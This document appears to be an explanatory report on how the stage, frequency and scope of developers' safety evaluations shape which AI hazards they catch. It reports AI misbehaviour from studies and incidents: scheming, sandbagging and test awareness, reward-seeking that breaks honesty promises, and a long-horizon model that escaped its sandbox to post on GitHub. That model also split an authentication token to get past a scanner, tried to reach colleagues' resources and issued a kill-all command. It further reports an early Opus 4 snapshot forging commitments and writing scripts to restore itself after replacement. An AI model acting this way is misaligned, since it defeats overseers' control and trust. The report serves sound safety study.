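# How the timing and scope of AI developers' safety evaluations affect what they find

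## What a developer's safety evaluation is and how it can miss a hazard

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or tends to do, used to judge whether the model could cause serious harm. AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), run these tests during training, before release and sometimes after it. They are concerned with severe harms, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The developer usually also decides when the test takes place, how long it lasts, which version of the model it covers and which dangers it looks for. These decisions limit which hazards the test can find.

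Researchers evaluate a model's safety by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the usual methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, so results can be compared across models and over time. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for flaws. A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. For example, one group attempts steps of a pathogen-synthesis protocol with the model's help, another attempts them with only web search, and the difference between their results estimates how much the model adds.

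Developers do much of their safety evaluation in-house. They also bring in outside evaluators, including nonprofits, firms, academics and government bodies, to test a model or review the developer's practices. The field of outside evaluators is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR reports. Some have recently begun working more closely with developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

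### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in some dangerous field. The Frontier Model Forum places it at the point where the model is strongest, usually after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring, limits on access). Testers try to get more out of the model, a process called elicitation, using methods such as better prompts, extra software tools and further training on the task.

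A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it lies about its work or acts outside its assignment. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem here because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would elsewhere. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

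A safeguard evaluation comes later, once the protections are in place. It measures how much harm a user can still get out of the model, mostly by attacking it with cleverly worded prompts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating the evaluation whenever the developer changes the training data or the protections, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

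These results can't substitute for one another. A model that refuses every request about hacking does well on a safeguard test, but that test doesn't measure how well the model could hack if someone stole it and trained it to stop refusing.

### What developers decide on the strength of a test

Developers use safety evaluations to decide whether their own staff (internal use) or the public may use a model, and what protections it needs first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The results can change a company's plans. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that with the right tools and access, its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how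 to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. The company has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Companies and governments rely "partially" on evaluations when they decide on releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the research with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

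OpenAI's frontier safety framework obliged it to act on Astra. Such a framework is a policy in which a developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, when it tests, and what it does if a model reaches a threshold, meaning a level of capability or risk that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity.

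METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit evaluator, found that twelve companies had a framework as of December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds and nine address when or how often to evaluate, but only seven state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. Elicitation matters because a threshold has no effect if the tests are too weak to show that a model has crossed it. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was doing so, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

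The European Union has a related instrument, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Act itself is law. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on these providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of them about outside evaluations.

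### Five conditions for finding a hazard

If a model is dangerous in some respect, five things have to go right for a reader to learn about the danger from an evaluation.

1. The hazard is in scope. Scope is everything an evaluation sets out to cover: the risks, the model version, the tools and safeguards, the uses and the scoring rule. Testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of and put on the list.
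2. The hazard is present in the version that the testers have. They often work on a checkpoint, a saved copy from some point in training, and the hazard may arrive afterwards with more training or a new tool.
3. Elicitation brings it out. The model has the dangerous ability or tendency, and the testers' prompts, tools and training make it appear.
4. The testers run enough trials to see it. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, it takes about 230 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it once.
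5. Somebody reports it. Developers usually publish results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and NPR notes that details of how they reached those results can be scant.

An old cybersecurity case shows that an evaluation's result can depend heavily on elicitation and repeated trials. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of memory flaw in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Another project then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% of these flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

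The chance that all five conditions hold is a product:

P(found and reported) = P(in scope) × P(present, given in scope) × P(elicited, given both) × P(seen, given all three) × P(reported, given all four)

Each chance is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula doesn't assume that the conditions are independent. They probably aren't, because testers who understand a risk well enough to list it are also more likely to know how to elicit it. The values in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

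| Condition, given those above it | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | 0.80 | 80% |
| Present in the tested version | 0.90 | 72% |
| Elicited | 0.70 | 50% |
| Seen in the trials | 0.90 | 45% |
| Reported | 0.95 | 43% |

No single step looks alarming, and yet in 57% of cases the reader never hears of the hazard. When the evaluation itself fails to find a real danger, the result is a missed hazard, or false negative. (A hazard that the testers find and leave out of the report has the same effect on the reader, though the remedy is different.)

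Raising elicitation from 0.7 to 0.9 would lift the total from 43% to 55%. Adding a second team that works on the same list of risks and the same checkpoint, but elicits, runs trials and reports independently of the first, would instead lift it from 43% to about 60%. Adding more such teams could not raise it above 72%, which is the chance that the hazard was in scope and in the tested version. If nobody put a danger on the list, the first factor is zero, and the quality of the testing makes no difference.

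### The gap between tests and real use

A model's performance in pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to three weaknesses.

Many benchmarks fail to measure what they are meant to. A multiple-choice format, for example, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have sometimes done worse in an evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern called sandbagging.

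Even a sound score may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. A study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Both studies concern everyday reliability. They are good evidence that a model's behaviour can change without a matching change in its scores, but much weaker evidence about how often developers overlook a capability that could cause a catastrophe.

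Lastly, nobody can foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, which a test designer might not have thought to try.

Under the five conditions, these are mostly failures of scope, where the test leaves out the relevant use, or of elicitation, where the model behaves differently in that use than in the test. Bengio and colleagues also find that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice because real tasks are messier than test questions, so a high score on a dangerous-capability benchmark can overstate the threat.

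### Why a clean result may mean little

A safety evaluation that finds no evidence of danger supports the claim that the model is not dangerous only to the extent that the evaluation was likely to find a danger if one existed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 30% chance that a model has a certain hazard, and an evaluation that never raises false alarms then reports no hazard. If the evaluation had a 43% chance of finding and reporting a hazard that is present, the observer should lower the estimate to about 20%. If it had a 95% chance, the observer should lower the estimate to about 2%, even though the published sentence could be identical in both cases.

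Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can't tell which of these cases they are in. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, so a test gives a lower bound on capability. When a model fails, the cause may be a missing ability or poor elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled method for telling whether elicitation has got the most out of a model, so they conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that finding no risks through red-teaming doesn't imply that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources.

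Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception to this strong position for misuse by people. In that case, testers don't need to find everything a model could do, as long as they are better than attackers at eliciting its abilities. If testers can work with a version that has no safeguards and train it for the dangerous task, and attackers can't, then a failed attempt by the testers is some evidence of what attackers could manage. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations met this standard in 2024. The exception doesn't extend to a model that acts on its own account, because such a model might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit.

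Some people who test models for a living are a bit more hopeful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalize results beyond the settings of the test. But he also thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of a long-term goal. So negative findings can together provide evidence that a hazard is absent, as long as each comes with an argument for why the test would have caught it.

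### Why developers set their own timetable and scope

Part of the explanation is that, according to NPR, no law requires third-party evaluation or specifies how extensive it should be, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. Where a disclosure law requires a company to publish a framework, as California's does, the company still chooses its own thresholds. Before release, outsiders can test a model only if the developer lets them.

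Developers can evaluate their own models quickly because they can test a model while it is still in training, fix what they find and test again without first negotiating access. They also know things that outsiders mostly don't, such as what data went into the model, what problems came up during development and how earlier versions scored.

Security is perhaps the best argument for limiting who can test a model. The most thorough capability tests use a model without safeguards, and anyone who stole that model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which amount to the model itself) would have everything the testers had. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the exception for misuse would then no longer hold, because attackers would have the same access as evaluators. If fewer people have access, there are fewer ways for the weights to leak, though a developer can also let outsiders work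 on its own premises.

However, the developer also has an interest in finishing quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, while much of the harm from a missed hazard would fall on people outside the company. Outside evaluators face time pressure too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, said in its disclosure on Astra that it had cut the scope of its assessment to fit the time OpenAI allowed. The developer also judges whether the risk that remains after testing is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate that judgement before the model is released.

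## Choosing the stage at which to test

A developer can test a model during training, before its staff start using it, before public release, and after release. A test at one stage can miss a hazard that would be obvious at another, because both the model and its surroundings change. Training keeps altering what the model can do and what it tends to do, and a model trained in a sealed-off environment may later have access to an employee's files, messages and internet connection.

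### During training

A model first learns from a vast amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and can test any of them.

Training is the only stage at which a developer can watch a hazard appear, trace it to a batch of data or a faulty grader, and go back to a checkpoint from before the problem. Tests at this stage can't show what the finished model will be capable of, because later training may add capabilities. They also can't show how well the release safeguards will hold, since those usually don't exist yet.

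Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that some hazards may be detectable midway through training but not in the final checkpoint. Its concern is scheming, which Apollo defines as a model covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. To escape detection in a given checkpoint, a schemer has to judge when to act well enough that it does nothing visibly wrong while its developers have effective oversight. The developers also have to understand its reasoning too poorly to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances.

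Apollo predicts that a tendency to scheme may surge at some point in post-training, while the model still writes out the reasoning behind it, and then stop being visible. This could happen because the model has practised the strategy for so long that it no longer needs to spell it out. The developer could also hide the tendency by accident, if staff notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Apollo argues that after enough rounds, this is hard to distinguish from training directly against the alarming reasoning, and the underlying tendency may well survive.

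Apollo wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as the finished model. They would test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and graders, and review a record of what the developer changed mid-run and why. A checkpoint test can only show that a model schemes in that test, so someone has to examine the tasks the model trained on to learn whether training rewarded scheming.

Apollo thinks it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain" about this. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in practice, so the method can't be checked against a real case. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. Its agreement with OpenAI may provide a first trial, since ITPro reports that Apollo will see unreleased models, training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions.

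### What tests of checkpoints have found

The experiments so far show something more modest, which is that a model's tendencies can change a great deal within a single run.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research in collaboration with OpenAI, compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental run that trained for capability and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being in an evaluation rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. In separate tests on OpenAI's o3 model, such reasoning caused the model to take fewer covert actions, like lying or secretly breaking a rule. A behaviour test late in training may therefore make a model look better behaved than it is.

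Test awareness in a fifth of samples wouldn't hide much misbehaviour by itself. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it is unaware of being tested and never when it is aware, and this awareness is spread evenly across the runs. The measured rate would fall from 9.8% at the early checkpoint to 7.9% at the late one. The drop would be larger if the share of aware samples kept growing in later models. More misbehaviour would also be hidden if models recognised tests without writing it down, which this measure can't count. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for RL training recommend tracking this awareness during training and setting "blocking thresholds" for it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

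In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a different tendency, following whatever the grader seems to reward over what the developers want. They made two copies of each checkpoint from a capabilities-focused run of o3, again without safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and to teach the other copy the reverse. In a coding task, both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish.

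At the early checkpoint, the copy that associated the grader with finishing the task broke the promise in 40% of runs, and the other copy did so in 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. This difference would be hard to find with an ordinary behaviour test at any stage, because a model that follows the grader acts like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

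Hazards can also appear late in a much shorter training run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained models to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated matters too, and saved a checkpoint every five steps over 40 steps. In the seven runs where the wider misbehaviour appeared, the models had on average done 93% of their learning on the coding task by the time it emerged. Somebody who tested a model just before it appeared and then let training continue would have missed the problem. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided the misbehaviour and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

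These results are a good reason to test more than one checkpoint, and especially not to rely on an early one. In all three experiments the worrying tendency was stronger at the later checkpoint, and a suitable test could still detect it there, so the results don't confirm Apollo's prediction that scheming can become hidden.

### What testing during training costs

Apollo expects that assessments of a training run would not delay releases, because they can happen during training. But the developer would have to let outsiders see large amounts of raw reasoning from unfinished models, and a competitor who obtained it could use it to copy the models' abilities.

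Acting on test results can take far more time and computing than the tests themselves. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring increases the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company was first running smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

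A model can also cause trouble during training, before developers have a test result to act on. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Because tests of saved checkpoints happen only at intervals, developers also need to monitor models continuously during training.

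### Before internal use

Safety policies long focused on testing models just before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that this was too late. Crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices make sense because the main risk falls on the person who uses the product, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer is only storing it or using it in-house.

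METR describes three ways an AI model could cause harm before its release. Someone could steal the model's weights and use them to cause harm. An employee could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model could pursue a goal that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside computers or persuading people to help it. A test just before release does little about theft, and it can't prevent misuse or misbehaviour that has already happened inside the company.

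At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It would also like them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their protections can't handle. Starting this early matters because training is harder to undo than release. A company can end misuse through its public service by withdrawing the model, but a thief can still take the weights as long as the company keeps them, even if it no longer uses the model.

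The argument shows that pre-release tests leave a gap, but it doesn't estimate how likely each danger is. Earlier tests wouldn't close the gap by themselves, because knowing that a model could help build a weapon doesn't protect it from theft unless the developer then improves its security. METR therefore also asks for better security, monitoring and disclosure. It still considers pre-release testing likely to be necessary, because such testing can stop outsiders from misusing a public service. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI have since confirmed the worry about models acting on their own, but they provide no evidence about theft or rogue employees.

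A test before internal use is the last chance to find a hazard before the model has access to anything valuable. Once a model is in internal use at OpenAI, employees can give it access to the wider internet, their Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 notes. Testers can't see how the model will use that access over days of real work unless they simulate those conditions.

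Testing a new model before internal use slows the developer's own research, because staff who would use the model to write code and run experiments have to wait for it. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter safety requirements also slow its releases.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring in 2026 and saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

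One case came up while OpenAI was running the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It worked for an hour until it found a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from posting anything outside, and then posted its result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

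In another case, the model was solving a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to fetch them from the evaluation's servers, but a scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works much like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the complete token never appeared in one piece. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

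OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, where its models had been losing track of them. Its old controls had mostly judged one action at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

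To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing resources, but failed. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command happened to time out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

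The result is fairly weak evidence that the new safeguards work. It comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no counts, and OpenAI points out that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour. The case is much better evidence about the old evaluations, which OpenAI had designed for models that stop when they hit an obstacle. Those evaluations missed the hazard of a model that keeps trying.

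It is less clear that only real use could have revealed the problem, because the sandbox escape took place during an evaluation. A long and realistic enough test in a better-sealed environment might have found the problem before any employee had access.

### Before public release

Testers can't examine the version that the public will get, with its safeguards in place, until shortly before release. Testing that version matters because late changes can undo earlier results. In the collaboration between Apollo and OpenAI, safety training cut o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 8.7% to 0.3%. When the researchers then trained it further for capability, the rate rose to 0.8%. The increase was small, but a developer who had tested only before the extra training would have missed it.

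Testing at this stage also delays release most directly. The tests need a final or near-final checkpoint, so, as Apollo Research points out, each day of testing delays the release by a day. Developers can reduce the delay by giving testers earlier versions. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work over several months. This gives testers more time, but some of their findings will concern versions that have since been replaced.

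Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, shows how much can change. Before release, Apollo tested an early snapshot in invented scenarios where scheming would help the model reach a goal. The snapshot schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, internally or externally. In one run it forged a legal commitment and wrote scripts meant to restore its own settings after its replacement. (The scripts contained errors and would probably have failed.)

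Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares this snapshot with the released model on seven tasks. Apollo found no significant difference in the overall rate of scheming in the version of the tasks where the instructions told the model to pursue its goal and that nothing else mattered. In the other version, which gave the model a goal without this pressure or, in one task, no goal at all, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. This drop was statistically significant, though the released model still schemed more often than any of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models that Apollo tested.

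The drop could mean that scheming had become hidden by the end of training, as Apollo later predicted can happen, or that Anthropic's further training had made the model more honest. Apollo didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model. It also found that models wrote about being in a test and acted on it in fewer than 1% of cases, which is mild evidence against concealment. Whatever caused the drop, the released model still schemed in some tests, so there was still ample evidence of scheming at the final checkpoint.

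Apollo has since become unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It hadn't known what safeguards Anthropic would add, and it found it hard to predict behaviour in real use from such artificial scenarios. It now thinks it should have recommended finding out where the scheming came from and doing more safety training before any deployment. An early test suits that kind of advice because the developer still has time to follow it.

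Even a good test of a model's final version leaves out what happened earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong evaluations found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it in internal use, and that somebody would notice if the model reasoned about it. Tests of the finished model bear mainly on the second claim. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly calls periodic risk assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for this kind of risk than assessing one model when it goes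 public.

### After release

Some hazards are too rare for any practical test to find reliably. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds ten million conversations a day with the model, it will happen about ten times a day. Release also exposes the model to people with real motives to misuse it and to uses that no tester thought of.

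Monitoring after release can find such hazards, but it is a poor way to learn what a model could do without its safeguards, since ordinary users never use that version. It doesn't delay release, but the people who first encounter a hazard bear the harm.

OpenAI nevertheless sees the long-horizon case as an argument for what it calls iterative deployment. It reasons that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should give a few people access, watch closely, pause to fix anything that goes wrong, and only then let more people in. OpenAI still regards tests before deployment as essential.

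One drawback is that a hazard found this way has already had a chance to do harm. In OpenAI's case, the company quickly closed the model's unauthorised submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The method was only a better way to train a small model. If OpenAI's model had posted a way to break into a widely used program, closing the page would not have stopped people who had already read it from using it.

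Supporters of gradual deployment can reply that limited access keeps the damage small, and that waiting for tests to anticipate everything would mean waiting forever. The strength of this reply depends on whether small failures tend to come before large ones. They did with a model that announced it was evading a scanner. But the kind of schemer that Apollo worries about behaves well for as long as oversight is effective, so its first visible failure could be serious. A pause can also limit the damage more when the model runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

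### Finding the version and date in a system card

A system card can include results from earlier versions of a model than the one released. The Claude Opus 4 system card attributed Apollo Research's warning to an "early" snapshot, but many readers seem to have assumed that it concerned the released model. Partly because of this misunderstanding, Apollo now intends to word its recommendations more precisely.

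The label matters for each test separately, since one card can combine results from several versions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through an interface, without access to the developer's live systems. These evaluators have worked with pre-release checkpoints, variants without refusal training or other safeguards, and models in internal use. Readers can tell from the label's wording roughly what a result can support.

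| Description of the tested model | What the testers had | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot or intermediate checkpoint | A copy from before training ended | Whatever later training added or removed |
| Helpful-only, or without safeguards | A variant that rarely refuses | How well the released safeguards work |
| Internal model | A model that staff use or study, possibly never released | How a released model differs from it |
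| Final or released version | What the public gets, or close to it | What happened during training and internal use |
| No version given | Unknown | Whether the result applies to the released model at all |

If the label is "early", a reader can next look for a repeat of the same test on the final version. The developer may report further safety training to fix a problem, but only repeating the test shows how far the fix worked. For Opus 4, the further training reduced scheming in one setting and made no significant difference in the other.

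By METR's standard, a test run the week before release is too late if employees have already been using the model widely for two months. To judge whether a test was timely, a reader needs to know when it was run, when internal use began, and when the model was released. If the card omits these dates, the next place to look is an outside evaluator's own report, as Apollo's was for comparing the released Opus 4 with the snapshot.

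## How often to test and how long a test needs

Because a model can become more dangerous after a test, its developer has to decide when to test again, how many days the testers get, and how many times they run each test.

### What obliges a developer to test again

A trigger is an event or date that obliges a developer to run its evaluations again. Safety frameworks use four main kinds. A fixed date is the easiest for outsiders to check, and it picks up progress that involves no new training, such as better scaffolding for an old model. A compute trigger applies once the developer has used some multiple of the compute behind the last tested model. It can catch a large training run that falls between two fixed dates, but not gains that come only from better prompting. A new release is another common trigger, though it leaves out models that only staff use. A framework can also call for tests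 after any "significant" change, which in principle covers everything but depends on the developer noticing the change and agreeing that it is significant.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on its coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition automatically.

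Anthropic must also produce an analysis outside this schedule in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed, and it then has 30 days to publish. Because the 30 days start with the determination, the rule doesn't limit how long staff can use the model before Anthropic makes one, but the next scheduled report must discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable.

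These rules set dates for reports, which is a little different from setting dates for tests. A risk report has to include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the rules don't say how recent the results must be. The gap between reports can also be longer than it sounds. Suppose Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date and doesn't judge it significantly more capable than earlier ones. If the current report comes out 30 days later and the next one six months after that, the public waits about seven months for a risk report that covers the model. (Readers would have the model's system card in the meantime.)

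GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, lists the risk reports among the commitments it introduced. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, so anyone who wants to know what it promises should check the version number first.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) still calls its separate Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the newer framework, models go through a suite of tests before deployment, and OpenAI then decides every six months whether to update the published safety report on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a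 month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. These exemptions are broad enough that OpenAI may often decide against an update.

OpenAI accepts a firmer duty for models covered by the EU's AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks, it will carry out a risk assessment and update the report as appropriate. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially raises the risk, and a serious incident.

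### How the frameworks score on frequency

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To earn full marks on the criterion for evaluation frequency, a framework has to commit the company to repeating its evaluations with the strongest elicitation available, both at regular intervals and as training compute grows. It also has to explain why the company chose that frequency.

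| Score for evaluation frequency | Developers |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic |
| 90% | Naver |
| 75% | Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind |
| 0% | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere |

Anthropic earned full marks for an earlier version of its policy, which set both a time interval and a compute trigger. The current rules on risk reports don't specify an amount of compute, so the policy would probably score lower today. Naver, a South Korean technology company, came second with a rule that calls for tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

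In METR's December 2025 count, nine of the twelve frameworks addressed the timing or frequency of evaluations, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which all scored zero with Stelling and colleagues. The results probably differ because METR counted any concrete statement about when to test, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule. Together, the two studies suggest that the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta addressed timing but did not set a regular schedule. xAI's framework fell short on both measures.

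A zero here reflects only the published text. A company could test every week without promising to, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice. But a written schedule matters more now that California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Outsiders can show that a company missed a six-month deadline much more easily than that it broke a promise to test "as appropriate", so the law may give cautious lawyers a reason to keep testing triggers vague.

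### Releases that count as too small to test

If a framework requires full tests only for significant changes, a developer can avoid them by treating a release as a minor update. This can happen even in good faith, because someone has to decide whether the new model is significantly more capable before running the full tests, which would provide the best evidence.

OpenAI partly addresses this with what it calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, which it may run when it updates a model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The results help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. This is sensible if the light tests run on every update and a change beyond a preset amount triggers the full set. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them. A light test can also miss a jump in one narrow field, for example if it measures general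 coding ability and the update has mostly made the model better at finding security flaws.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a framework requires full tests when a capability has grown by 50%, and a developer releases five updates that each raise it by 20%. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, none of them requires a test, even though the fifth model is about 2.5 times as capable as the original. If it compares each update with the last model that went through full tests, the third update requires one, because the capability has by then grown by about 73%.

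Both companies choose the safer kind of baseline. Anthropic compares a new model with those whose risks it has publicly analysed, and OpenAI considers what has changed since it last updated the report. OpenAI's exemption for a forthcoming model is weaker. It can skip an update if a successor is due within a month, but if the successor is delayed, the old model stays in use with an old report, and the framework has no rule for that case.

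### How much a capability can grow between tests

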